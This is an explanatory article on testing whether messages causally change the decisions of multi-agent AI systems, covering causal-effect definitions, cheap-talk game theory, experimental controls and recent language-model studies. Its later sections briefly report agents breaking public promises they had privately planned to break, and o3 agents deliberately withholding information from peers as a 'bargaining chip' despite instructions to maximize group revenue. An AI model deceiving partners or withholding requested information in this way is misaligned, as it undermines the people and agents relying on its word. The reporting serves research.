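# Testing whether communication changes the decisions of AI agents

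## What it means for a message to cause a decision

A multi-agent system is a group of software agents that act in a shared setting, often after sending one another messages. In earlier research, the agents were mostly small neural networks that learned simple games by trial and error. Many are now large language models that debate exam questions, split up programming work or negotiate prices in ordinary English. People who build or study these systems often want to know whether the messages cause the agents to act differently. A transcript cannot show this, because one agent's words and another agent's actions may both result from something that both agents already knew.

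Two delivery agents must each choose between route A and route B, and both read the same weather forecast, which predicts flooding on B. One of them announces "A", and then both take route A. The agent that produces the message is the sender, and the agent whose decision might depend on it is the receiver. If we delete the announcement and run the receiver again from the same point, it still has the forecast and still takes route A. The forecast accounts for the announcement and for both choices. Someone reading only the log might conclude that the receiver followed the sender, because the log shows an announcement followed by a matching choice.

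### The effect of one message

Let $Y(m)$ be the decision that the receiver makes after message $m$, and $Y(\varnothing)$ the decision that the same receiver makes in the same situation without it. The effect of the message is the difference, $Y(m) - Y(\varnothing)$. If route A counts as 1 and route B as 0, the effect in the forecast example is $1 - 1 = 0$. Statisticians usually define a causal effect this way, as the difference between one unit's two potential responses. Holland (1986) set out this definition for treatments of every kind in *Statistics and Causal Inference*.

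In an ordinary run we see only one of the two responses, because the message either arrived or did not. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference and described two ways around it. One is to assume that the unit stays the same between trials. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off, for example, sees both responses unless the light was already flickering by itself. The other is to estimate an average effect instead of the effect on a single unit, by exposing some units to the treatment and others to the control and comparing the means. For messages, that average effect is $E[Y(m)] - E[Y(\varnothing)]$.

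The light-switch method suits software agents far better than people, because an experimenter can restart a receiver from a saved state, with no memory of the earlier trial. But language-model agents usually pick their words partly at random, so the same receiver in the same situation may choose route A on one attempt and route B on the next. One run with the message and one without it therefore prove very little. With repeated runs, the experimenter can estimate how much the message changes the probability of each choice. If the receiver takes route A in 90 of 100 replays with the message and in 60 of 100 without it, the message raises the probability of route A by about 30 percentage points, although nobody can tell in which replays it changed the decision.

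Holland also insisted that an effect is always relative to an alternative. The alternative to a message may be silence, a message with different content, or a placebo message (one that matches the original in format and length but contains no relevant information). A claim that a message mattered is incomplete without a stated alternative.

### Signaling without listening

Much of the research on communicating agents has looked at the sender's side, where the evidence is easier to collect. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, gave the two sides separate names. An agent shows positive signaling if its messages are statistically dependent on what it observed or on what it does. An agent shows positive listening if some message from another agent changes its behavior. In symbols, with $\pi(o, m)$ for the receiver's policy given observation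 $o$ and message $m$, positive listening requires a message for which

$$\lVert \pi(o, m) - \pi(o, \mathbf{0}) \rVert_\tau > 0,$$

where $\mathbf{0}$ is an empty message and the double bars measure the distance between the courses of action that the agent would be expected to follow. Lowe and colleagues concede that both definitions are very loose and that most agents able to communicate will meet them to some degree. The useful question is how much.

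Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, tightened the second definition. Their version compares the message the receiver has just received with a special "silence" message and, in its simplest form, requires only that the chosen action differ. They also added a degree of sensitivity, which is the number of other messages that would have led to a different action. A receiver that treats every symbol as "go" and only silence as "wait" has a sensitivity of one, however many symbols the sender can use, because it responds to whether a symbol was sent and ignores which one.

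Lowe and colleagues showed that an agent can learn to signal its plans even when its partner ignores the signals. They trained pairs of agents on matrix games, in which each player picks an action and a table of payoffs fixes both rewards. Before acting, the agents took turns sending one symbol each. The symbols were cheap talk, meaning that they did not change the payoffs or commit anyone to an action. Both agents could see both payoff tables, and their interests overlapped only in part. The training method, REINFORCE, makes an action more likely when a good reward follows it.

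With the same payoff table in every round, no useful signaling appeared. The agents settled on one action, or cycled between actions when their interests were opposed. So the experimenters drew new payoffs at random each round, which made the partner's next move harder to predict and gave the agents a reason to talk. Now the messages did predict the sender's action. The measure was speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own later action $a$:

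$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

The mutual information between an agent's message and its next action is zero when the message carries no information about the action, and with two equally likely actions it can reach about 0.69. In games with two actions per player, it averaged 0.187, compared with 0.001 for agents that sent random symbols. Plots of the learned behavior also showed one agent clearly signaling its next move. By the field's standards at the time, these results looked like communication.

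Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents in the same way but replaced every message, before delivery, with a random symbol. A sender's choice of message therefore could not influence its partner or earn a reward. The experimenters still computed speaker consistency from the symbol the sender had originally chosen. The table gives their results for three sizes of game.

| Training condition | 2×2 games | 4×4 games | 8×8 games |
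|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for talking and acting | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling made no detectable difference. The rewards hardly changed either, and in the 2×2 games they were between 1.39 and 1.43 in all four conditions. A direct test on the ordinary agents, the causal influence of communication (CIC), was consistent with this, since changing a message seldom changed the partner's choice.

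The correlation arises because each agent was a single neural network whose inner layers fed two outputs, one for the action and one for the message. To choose good actions, the network has to arrange its inner representation so that a straight boundary separates the situations that call for one action from those that call for another. The message output also divides this representation with straight boundaries, so it tends to group the situations in a similar way. This happens even with random weights, which is why speaker consistency survived when the experimenters never trained the message output. When they used separate networks for messages and actions, most of the speaker consistency disappeared. Lowe and colleagues write that it "completely disappears", which is fair for the 2×2 and 8×8 games but too strong for the 4×4 games, where about a quarter remained. Some leftover correlation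 is unsurprising, since both networks still receive the same payoff tables, just as both delivery agents receive the same forecast.

The receivers did not exploit the signal even though it was informative. To find out why, the experimenters trained small additional networks to predict an agent's action with and without its message as an input. Leaving the message out did not significantly reduce accuracy, because the payoff tables already contained the information the message could have added.

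The same pattern held when the agents remembered the previous five rounds and learned by a different algorithm. In 2×2 games, speaker consistency was 0.169 by default, 0.195 with scrambling and 0.016 with separate networks. Lowe and colleagues conjecture that the pattern could arise wherever talking and acting share layers, but they don't claim that it is common. A language-model agent writes its messages and picks its actions with the same weights, often from the same prompt, so we should expect its messages and actions to be correlated whether or not any other agent uses the messages. In *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey of the field, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) conclude more generally that positive signaling does not guarantee communication, because the receiver may ignore even a very informative message.

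Recent work on language models shows how hard it is to establish a message's effect on its receiver. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had agents built on four language models exchange strings of numbers before playing two-player games. The numbers were far from random, but the researchers say that this does not establish communication, so they tested whether a receiver's action was associated with the most frequent number in the message it received. In one-shot games, none of 53 testable combinations of model, game and personality showed an association when a random-number generator supplied the message. An association appeared in 21 of 60 combinations when agents wrote numbers under instructions to communicate, and in 23 of 57 when agents wrote numbers with no communicative purpose, where chance alone would give about three.

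This is better evidence than speaker consistency because it concerns the receiver, but it is still an association. In that experiment, one agent wrote first and the other replied after reading the first message. The opening message could have shaped both the reply and the first agent's later action, which would link the two even if the first agent ignored the reply. Numbers written without any communicative purpose also did as well as the deliberate signals, so the receivers may have been responding to something other than an attempt to communicate.

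### Six questions inside one

"Does communication matter?" covers at least six questions, each of which calls for its own comparison.

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does having a channel matter? | Whole runs with messages allowed, against whole runs without |
| Does receiving this message matter? | This message against none, in the same situation |
| Does its content matter? | This message against one of the same form with different content |
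| Does its apparent source matter? | The same words under the partner's name and under another |
| Does a separate sender add anything? | A message from another agent, against the same extra effort by one agent |
| Does composing a message change the sender's own choice? | A sender that must announce before choosing, against one that only chooses |

The channel question is the broadest, and a positive answer doesn't explain why the channel made a difference. Lazaridou and Baroni note, for instance, that if trained agents do worse after losing their channel, this is weak evidence that they were communicating, because the channel's extra components may have helped them learn without ever carrying a message that any agent used.

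A message can change an agent's decision even when its content is irrelevant to that decision. In the experiments of *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026), a language model answered multiple-choice questions, in some conditions with a message from another agent. Supplying a message that belonged to a different question changed between 4% and 30% of the model's answers, depending on the test population. Rerunning the model alone with nothing changed reproduced every answer, so these changes were not due to chance. Merely rotating the order of the answer options changed between 7% and 75% of answers. An experiment that only deletes messages will count changes unrelated to what the sender meant as effects of communication.

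The effect of a message's content is clearest when the sender holds a fact that the receiver needs. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) describes such a case, in which agents pass each other internal vectors instead of text. On an artificial task, a small receiver scored 8.6% without a message, 72.9% with the right one, and 9.3% with one taken from an example that had a different answer. When the experimenters swapped the sender's fact for another, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and chose the answer that fitted the new fact in 72.9%. That last figure is hard to explain by anything except content, because the experimenters had chosen in advance which answer the new fact would support. A larger model on a harder task scored 100% with the right message, 9.8% with none, and 0% with a mismatched one, so a mismatched message can mislead the receiver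 and is not equivalent to sending no message. On ordinary science questions the gain was smaller, from 72.6% to 80.8%.

In most systems, a message's words and the name attached to them arrive together, so its apparent source is easy to overlook. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) treat content, attribution and source as separate hypotheses and vary who a text appears to come from.

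The evidence conflicts most on whether a separate sender adds anything. In a typical debate system, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise. The group often beats a single copy answering once, but it has also drawn more samples and spent longer reasoning. *PACE* (2026) repeats an earlier criticism that many papers compare debate only with one directly prompted model, which does not separate the effect of communication from that of extra effort. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) also compares debate with an equal-effort alternative, a majority vote over nine independent samples. Across 23 small models, debate among three agents over three rounds beat a lone agent by 3.3 points on school mathematics, 6.6 on a broad knowledge exam and 5.7 on commonsense questions. Compared with the majority vote, debate's advantage was indistinguishable from zero on mathematics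 and the knowledge exam, and debate scored 2.3 points lower on commonsense questions.

Another way to equalize effort is to let each agent revise its own answer alone. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), revising alone matched or beat debate for all three models on a hard version of the knowledge exam. The gap was largest on hard arithmetic problems, where one model's agents certainly responded to their peers but would have done better without them. That model scored 24.7% on its first attempt, 20.7% after debate and 48.3% after correcting itself alone.

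By contrast, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) finds that at comparable computing budgets, debate gained 1.3 points over repeated sampling by one agent, and a layered system of five models gained 2.7. But those five models differ from one another, and pooling different models could help by itself. Taken together, these results leave open the possibility that other agents help, but it is unsafe to credit an improvement to communication unless the comparison gives a lone agent the same chance to think again.

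In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the revisions agents made with and without a message. Agents first solved each problem alone, and the researchers froze these solutions. A receiver then revised its answer, either after reading a sender's full reasoning or with no message. The messages changed many decisions, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled, so average accuracy barely changed. On medical exam questions, estimated accuracy was 70.28% after revision without a message and 70.89% with one. When the receiver started out wrong and the sender right, the receiver ended up right 80% of the time with the message and 7% without it. When the receiver started out right and the sender wrong, it stayed right 42% of the time with the message and 98% without it. Over 720 paired revisions, 86 came out right only with the message and 75 only without it. Some of these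 differences must be due to chance, since both revisions involve random sampling, but chance cannot plausibly explain a gap between 7% and 80%.

The last question in the table is whether sending a message changes the sender's own behavior. Announcing a plan might commit an agent to it or prompt the agent to think it through, in which case communication would change behavior even if no one read the announcement. The nearest evidence comes from studies of broken promises. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents state a private intention, make a public announcement, and then act. When agents departed from their announcements, most had already planned to do so privately, and this share was over 90% in the conditions with the most deception. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), the agent's reasoning did not mention its earlier announcement in 23% to 55%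 of broken promises, depending on the model. One agent announced that it would catch one fish, took five, and reasoned only about how many fish the lake could sustain.

Both findings suggest that announcements often have little influence on the agents that make them. Neither is conclusive, because an announcement can influence an agent that never mentions it, and because neither finding compares senders that had to make an announcement with senders that did not. A test that made this comparison would also have to hide the announcement from the other agents, so that their reactions could not affect the sender's choice.

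### Direct and total effects

All of these comparisons become harder when the interaction continues after the message. A message in round one may prompt a reply, and the reply may alter an action in round two, so by round ten the receiver may face a different history than it would have without the message. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) distinguishes the total effect of a cause from its direct effect. The total effect is the change in the outcome when an experimenter changes the cause and lets everything downstream change with it, while the direct effect is the change that remains when everything between the cause and the outcome is held constant.

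Let $h$ stand for the record of replies, actions and later messages that lies between the message and the decision under study. Then, for a decision $Y$,

$$\text{total effect} = E[Y(m)] - E[Y(\varnothing)],$$

$$\text{direct effect} = E[Y(m, h)] - E[Y(\varnothing, h)].$$

The record develops freely in the first line, so it may differ between the two terms, but it is the same in both terms of the second line. Nothing happens between the message and the decision immediately after it, so changing only the message while keeping the earlier history fixed gives the direct effect on that decision.

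The direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. In Pearl's example, a contraceptive pill is suspected of causing blood clots, but it also prevents pregnancy, which promotes clots. The pill may therefore raise the risk directly while lowering it indirectly. Similarly, a promise to cooperate may make the receiver more cooperative at once but, after the sender breaks it, less cooperative for the rest of the game.

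A direct effect also depends on which record the experimenter holds fixed. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, which works only when taken with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if the aspirin is held at the patient's untreated level, which is none, but it works if the aspirin is held at a normal dose. Similarly, a receiving agent might act on a proposal only after a second message confirms it. The proposal then appears to do nothing if the fixed record contains no confirmation, but it decides the outcome if the record contains one. In Pearl's terms, the natural direct effect uses the level that would have occurred without the treatment, and the controlled direct effect uses a level that the experimenter picks. Human studies usually cannot measure the natural direct effect, because that would require testing the same people both with and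 without the treatment. This obstacle is much smaller for software agents that can restart from a saved state.

The delivery agents show how two of the six questions can have opposite answers even in a single round. Suppose that the receiver obeys a simple rule: follow the announcement if there is one, and otherwise follow the forecast. Suppose also that the sender always announces whatever route the forecast favors. An experimenter compares a hundred runs with the channel and a hundred without, and finds the same routes in both. Deleting single announcements changes nothing either. It would be natural to report that the receiver ignores its partner. But replace "A" with "B", and the receiver drives into the flood every time. With A again counting as 1 and B as 0,

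$$Y(\text{“A”}) - Y(\varnothing) = 0, \qquad Y(\text{“A”}) - Y(\text{“B”}) = 1.$$

The receiver's choice depends entirely on what the message says, but having the channel has made no difference so far because the sender has only repeated what the receiver would have worked out alone. The receiver is listening by Lowe and colleagues' definition, since some message would change its behavior, but it is not listening to "A" by Cope and Schoots's definition, since it would have made the same choice without a message.

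Lorè and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Granite, one of the four language models they tested in repeated games. Allowing messages cut the rate at which Granite agents switched actions from one round to the next by 73.5 points. But with the history fixed, showing or hiding the current message had almost no immediate effect on expected switching. They think the large effect probably built up through earlier messages and the play that followed them.

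## Building a scenario in which an effect could show

When both delivery agents read the forecast, the receiver can find the dry route without help, so deleting a truthful announcement changes nothing. If only the sender reads the forecast, and floods hit the two routes equally often, the receiver picks the dry route about half the time without a message. With a truthful message that it understands and follows, it picks the dry route every time. If an experimenter finds no improvement in this version, the communication failed somewhere. In the original version, the same result could simply mean that the receiver didn't need help.

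The new version is a positive control, a case in which the receiver cannot decide well without the message, so a working test should find an effect. A negative control is a case in which the message should make no difference. If an effect appears there, it suggests that the test is measuring something other than what the experimenter intended.

### Who knows what

*PACE*, whose main comparison sets coordination against extra computation, also gives an exact condition for when messages can inform anyone. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $X_{\text{shared}}$ the evidence that every agent has, and $X_1, \dots, X_K$ the evidence that each of $K$ agents holds privately. Messages can add information about the answer only if

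$$I(Y; X_1, \dots, X_K \mid X_{\text{shared}}) > 0.$$

The left-hand side is the information about $Y$ that all the private evidence together adds to the shared evidence. If it is zero, no exchange can help an ideal reasoner, because agents make their messages from their evidence and some random choices, and neither contains anything new about $Y$. A real model may still improve, because reading and replying gives it another chance to reason. A task with fully shared evidence is therefore a negative control for information transfer, but accuracy may still change.

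The condition applies to the private evidence as a whole. Suppose three agents each see one coin flip and must say whether the total number of heads is odd. Knowing one or two of the flips leaves the chance of an odd number at 50%, but knowing all three gives the answer. An experimenter who gave a receiver only one partner's message at a time would find that neither message helped.

### What the agents stand to gain

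The economic theory of cheap talk explains when a receiver that lacks a fact still has good reason to ignore a sender who offers it. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a company that must give a job applicant either a demanding or an undemanding position. Only the applicant knows her ability, and the company thinks high and low ability equally likely. It earns 1 from putting an able person in the demanding job, 3 from putting a less able person in the undemanding one, and nothing from a mismatch. If the applicant also wants the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, so the company learns nothing from the claim. It then chooses the undemanding job, which earns it 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one.

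Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed the ground between these extremes. They showed that a sender whose interests partly conflict with the receiver's can still communicate, but only vaguely, by reporting which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected errors in one of their proofs, and the theorem stands.)

A simple case shows why. Let the sender know a number $t$ that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to $t$, the sender would like the action to be $t + b$, and each loses the square of the distance from its own target. Exact reports cannot survive, because the sender would always exaggerate. But suppose it reports only whether $t$ is below or above a cutoff $c$. The receiver answers with the midpoint of the reported range, either $c/2$ or $(1+c)/2$. At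 the cutoff, the sender must be indifferent between the two, so its preferred action lies halfway between them:

$$c + b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{c}{2} + \tfrac{1+c}{2}\right), \quad\text{which gives}\quad c = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2b.$$

With $b = 0.1$, the cutoff is 0.3. When $b$ reaches 0.25, the lower range disappears and no message can be informative. An experimenter can vary $b$ across conditions and check whether messages lose their influence as interests diverge.

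Theory doesn't guarantee that messages will matter, though. Farrell and Rabin point out that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender, knowing this, has no reason to say anything meaningful. Neither could do better by changing its behavior alone. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome absurd when two parties share a language and have no reason to deceive each other, as is usually true of cooperating language-model agents. A null result with such agents would be surprising and worth investigating, but it would not contradict the theory.

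After sending a message about its plans, the sender can still change its mind. Farrell and Rabin use two games to show the difference payoffs make. In each cell, the row player's payoff comes first.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Low effort** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

| Stag Hunt | Stag | Rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
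| **Rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose partner makes a high effort gets 8 points for low effort and 7 for high effort. If the partner makes a low effort, the player gets 6 for low effort and 5 for high effort. Low effort gives one more point in both cases. A promise can change what a player believes its partner will do, but low effort is still the better choice whatever the player believes. Messages should therefore have no effect on the actions of self-interested players in a single round.

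In the Stag Hunt, the best action depends on what the partner will do. If $p$ is the probability that the partner hunts stag, the expected payoff is $9p$ for hunting stag and $8p + 7(1-p) = 7 + p$ for hunting rabbits. Hunting stag is better when $9p > 7 + p$, that is, when $p > 7/8$. Both players hunting stag and both hunting rabbits are equilibria. A message can change the receiver's action if it raises the receiver's estimate of $p$ from below $7/8$ to above it.

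Theorists disagree about whether talking should help players coordinate on hunting stag. The announcement "I will hunt stag" is what Farrell and Rabin call self-committing, because a sender who expects to be believed has a reason to carry it out. But it is not self-signaling, because the sender would want the receiver to believe it even if it were false. A player who secretly plans to hunt rabbits earns 8 if the partner hunts stag and only 7 otherwise. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that the receiver therefore has no reason to believe the message. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of this argument but suspect that talking would still help a good deal.

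Small changes in the payoffs can remove the dispute. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) uses a four-player Stag Hunt in which everyone earns 10 if all four hunt stag, a hare hunter always earns 3, and anyone who hunts stag without full support earns nothing. A hare hunter gains nothing by luring the others to the stag, so no player has a motive to lie. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff if a player believes there is more than a 30% chance that all three others will join. When each of four different language models could broadcast one word before acting, cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7%.

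An effect in a Prisoner's Dilemma is harder to interpret. Lorè and colleagues found that messages raised the share of cooperative actions by 18 to 23 percentage points in each of their four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. But their agents played ten rounds without knowing when the game would end, and cooperation can be rational in repeated play because a partner may punish defection later. Farrell and Rabin also note that people often treat even a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma as a coordination game, cooperating if they think the other player will. A positive result in this game may therefore mean that the agents' decisions depend on something besides the stated payoffs.

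### Actions, timing and scoring

Language models are trained on many discussions of famous games, so a model that recognizes a Prisoner's Dilemma may repeat a textbook answer. Lorè and colleagues showed their agents the payoffs without naming the game, and called the actions A and B. They also used the same four payoffs, 5, 3, 1 and 0, in every game and changed only which outcome earned which amount, so differences between games cannot come from larger numbers. However, A was always the cooperative action, so a habit of answering "A" would look like cooperation. Swapping the labels in half the runs would distinguish that habit from cooperation. The problem does not affect their main measure, how often an agent switches actions between rounds, because it ignores which action the agent repeats.

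One of their games, Harmony, can serve as a negative control for coordination. In Harmony, A earns more than B whatever the partner does, so sensible players have nothing to coordinate. Yet messages cut switching by 43.5 points. Without messages, both agents alternated perfectly between A and B in 591 of 600 Harmony games played by Qwen, one of the four models. These agents were hardly responding to the payoffs, so the messages must have done something other than solve a coordination problem. Before letting agents communicate, it is worth checking that they choose a clearly better action when they play alone.

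The message has to arrive before the decision. If the second agent reads the first agent's message before writing its own, it is hard to separate the effects of the two messages, as in the number exchanges that Buscemi and colleagues studied. Lorè and colleagues avoided this by withholding the first message until the second agent had written its own, then revealing both. But agents that can't see each other's messages while writing may announce incompatible plans. A scenario with a single sender avoids both problems.

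But sometimes the sender cannot know what to say until someone asks. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), one agent had a table of yes-or-no service decisions and another had the error code to look up. Under a limit of 64 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a fixed rule that sent as many rows as would fit led to 74 correct answers out of 100. When the agent with the code spoke first, all 100 were correct. Speaking first gave no advantage when the table holder already knew the code, or when a program packed smaller tables into a compact notation. A null result from a one-message design may only mean that the sender had to guess what the receiver needed.

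The receiver should give its decision in a form that a program can check, such as one of two letters or a number. A second model that reads the transcript to judge whether the message influenced the receiver has only the same evidence as a human reader, an announcement and a matching choice. The experimenter should also decide in advance which outcome counts, because messages can raise one measure and lower another. In a game where four agents could pay into a common pot and punish one another, Madmoun and Lahlou found that messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the maximum but cut average earnings from 184 to 128 tokens.

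Experimenters also need a rule for scoring invalid answers. Chu and Shen set a fixed, heavy penalty for them before the evaluation. In one experiment, a small model produced 19 invalid answers in 288 cases, all in the condition that gave it the complete evidence. That condition did worse than the alternative in six of nine settings when the penalties were included, but better in all nine when only valid answers were counted. Both results are correct, so an experimenter who chose the scoring rule afterwards could report either conclusion.

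### A hidden profile as a positive control

Stasser and Titus (1985) devised a task in which a group holds enough evidence to find the best option, but no member can find it alone. The evidence every member has favors a worse option, and the evidence for the best one is divided among them. In such "hidden profile" experiments, human groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows and miss the best option.

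The appendix of *PACE* contains a version for five language-model agents. In each item, the agents choose among four candidates, each scored from 1 to 5 on ten equally weighted criteria. All five agents see four of the criteria. The other six are divided among the agents so that each sees two, and some go to more than one agent. On the six criteria that each agent sees, one candidate, the decoy, outscores the best candidate, the target, by 6 points. Across all ten criteria, the target wins by 38 to 32.

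These scores meet all of those conditions. The decoy gets 5 on each shared criterion and 2 on each split one, and the target gets the reverse.

| | Four shared criteria | Two split criteria | One agent's view | All six split criteria | All ten criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | 20 | 4 | 24 | 12 | 32 |
| Target | 8 | 10 | 18 | 30 | 38 |

With these scores, each split criterion that an agent learns cuts the decoy's lead by 3. An agent that knows two of them sees the decoy ahead by 6. If a partner sends two more, the candidates tie at 28 points each, and a fifth criterion puts the target ahead. No single partner can provide enough evidence to put the target ahead. An experimenter who removed one early message would probably find no effect, even if the agents used every message correctly. The item suits comparing whole runs or testing the last message an agent needs.

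*PACE* reports results on 200 items for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Given all the evidence in one prompt, the model chose the target 92.5% of the time, so it could do the task. When five agents voted without talking, they were right 7.7% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four candidates, because every view pointed to the decoy. With debate, accuracy rose to 18.2%.

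In a placebo condition, where the experimenters replaced the messages with ones from other items, accuracy was even higher, at 24.8%. If almost every agent starts with the decoy, anything that makes the agents doubt it moves accuracy toward chance. In the logs, an agent whose four partners all named the decoy abandoned it 4% of the time in real debate and 63% of the time with placebo messages. The real messages mostly reinforced the mistake, and every agent mentioned all its private criteria in only 6% of items. The placebo was imperfect, since the same four candidate names recurred in every item and the placebo runs used 48% more tokens. Even so, the rise from 7.7% to 18.2% with real messages is poor evidence that the agents pooled what they knew.

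For this reason, it helps to record which option a receiver chooses as well as whether it is right. Pooling evidence should move choices from the decoy to the target, while confusion would spread them over all the alternatives. It would also help to add a condition in which the experimenter writes a message listing every private score. If receivers then choose the target, messages can change decisions in the scenario, and any failure of the agents' own messages is due to what they choose to write.

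### Finding where communication broke down

A positive control can fail for several reasons. Chu and Shen separate them by building tasks whose rules determine the correct answer or exact probability. They then check whether the message format can carry the needed information, whether the sender includes it, and whether the receiver uses it correctly.

In the simplest example, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Each type is equally likely. If the agents exchange connector types, they know whether the order is right. If they exchange only their estimates of the chance of a match, each correctly reports 50% and neither learns anything. Both reason perfectly, but their estimates leave out the connector types they need to compare.

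Chu and Shen measure this loss with the logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecast more heavily the less probability it gave to what happened. Let $S$ be the shared evidence, $U$ all the private evidence and $P^*$ the exact probabilities that the agents would report. The lowest expected penalty that anyone could achieve is the conditional entropy $H$, so the unavoidable cost of sending probabilities in place of facts is

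$$\Delta_P = H(Y \mid S, P^*) - H(Y \mid S, U).$$

For the connectors, $\Delta_P$ is $\log 2$, about 0.69. It is zero when three agents read separate sensors with independent errors, because a receiver can then combine their probabilities exactly. Across nine tasks designed to have different losses, the extra penalty for Qwen3.5-27B, the larger of the study's two main models, was always within 0.020 of the calculated loss, which no better prompt or receiver could have recovered.

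The agents caused the remaining failures. To find where these failures occurred, Chu and Shen recorded which facts reached the receiver, and they also gave the same model all the evidence directly.

| Did the needed facts arrive? | Does the model succeed with all the evidence? | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The sender omitted them, or the format or length limit kept them out |
| Yes | Yes | The receiver misused the message |
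| Yes or no | No | The task is too hard for this model to test communication |

On a harder version of the connector task, Qwen3.5-27B made 7 errors in 60 cases after discussion. In each of the 7, the model was missing a fact it needed, and it answered correctly when given the full evidence. The experimenters' rules contributed to these errors by advising the first speaker to send at most two facts when three were relevant. On a lookup table with 1,024 entries, the model received the whole table but still got 3 of 25 cases wrong. It got all 25 right with the same prompts and a larger allowance for reasoning, so those 3 errors came from how it used the message.

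A sender may also have the right fact, know that someone wants it, and not send it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tried to separate unwillingness from inability by automating one side of the exchange. Ten copies of a model each held some of 100 pieces of information and needed the others' pieces to finish tasks. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and the instructions told all of them to maximize the group's revenue. A simple scripted strategy completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds, and the study used this as the upper limit.

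In one condition, the system automatically requested every missing piece, so the agents only had to decide whether to share. In another, it automatically granted every request, so the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit finished work. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the ceiling for some of the eight models, with five runs per condition.

| Model | Agents do everything | Requests automatic | Sharing automatic |
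|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was poor at asking and submitting. OpenAI's o3 was good at asking and submitting but did not share readily. Its private notes suggest it was holding back on purpose. In one, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". A small payment for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output.

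The results for o3-mini are harder to explain. When its agents made their own requests, the group reached half the ceiling, and the number of truthful replies was about 95% of the number of requests. When requests were automatic, the group reached only 17% of the ceiling. The agents had no less reason to share, so unwillingness alone cannot explain the drop. The automatic requests may have overwhelmed them or changed how they understood the situation. Automating one side of the exchange helps locate a fault, but it also changes the conditions for the other side.

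### How scenarios fail

A baseline at 0% or 100% limits what an experiment can reveal. In the four-player Stag Hunt, cooperation without messages was 0%, so messages could only raise it or do nothing. With messages it was 96.7%, which left almost no room to test whether a better message would raise it further. When Madmoun and Lahlou used two pairs of related models instead of four different ones, the baseline was 52.2%, so an effect in either direction could show. Lorè and colleagues had the opposite problem with Qwen, whose agents switched actions 94.4% of the time without messages, so messages could hardly have made them less stable. A short pilot run is enough to find such problems, and changing the payoffs or the difficulty often fixes them.

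The choice of measure can also create a floor. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) used the same game but added a player who always announced "stag" and then hunted hare. Group cooperation requires all four players to hunt stag, so it necessarily fell to 0%. Individual choices were more informative. The honest players hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 50% overall.

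Prompts can produce the effect being tested. Madmoun and Lahlou publish their prompts in full, and those for agents with and without a communication channel differ in more than the messages. Agents without a channel had to analyze "the risk of coordination failure". Agents with one first had to pick a word that would help them coordinate, which gave them an extra round of reasoning about cooperation. They then had to analyze the others' words and consider whether these signaled an intent to cooperate. These instructions may account for some of the rise from 0% to 96.7%. A fairer comparison would use the same prompts in both conditions and deliver random words in one of them.

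Information can reach the receiver by another route, as the forecast did. In repeated games, it can come from earlier actions. A partner who has hunted stag four times has little need to say it will do so again. Experimenters can check for this by running the receiver without the message and confirming that it does no better than the remaining evidence allows.

Wording can matter more than the communication itself. El Mir and colleagues arranged four agents in a ring, so that each saw messages from only two of the other three. All four cooperated in 5% of rounds when the prompt explained this, and in every round when they saw the same messages without the explanation. The researchers suspect that mentioning the restriction made agents worry about the player whose messages they could not see. But the prompt without the explanation also left out the number of players, and it led to more cooperation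 even when every agent could see every message (100% against 70%), so some of the difference has nothing to do with hidden messages. The order of the options can have a similar effect, as *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* showed by rotating exam answers. Experimenters can guard against both problems by testing several wordings and orders, and by using the same ones with and without messages.

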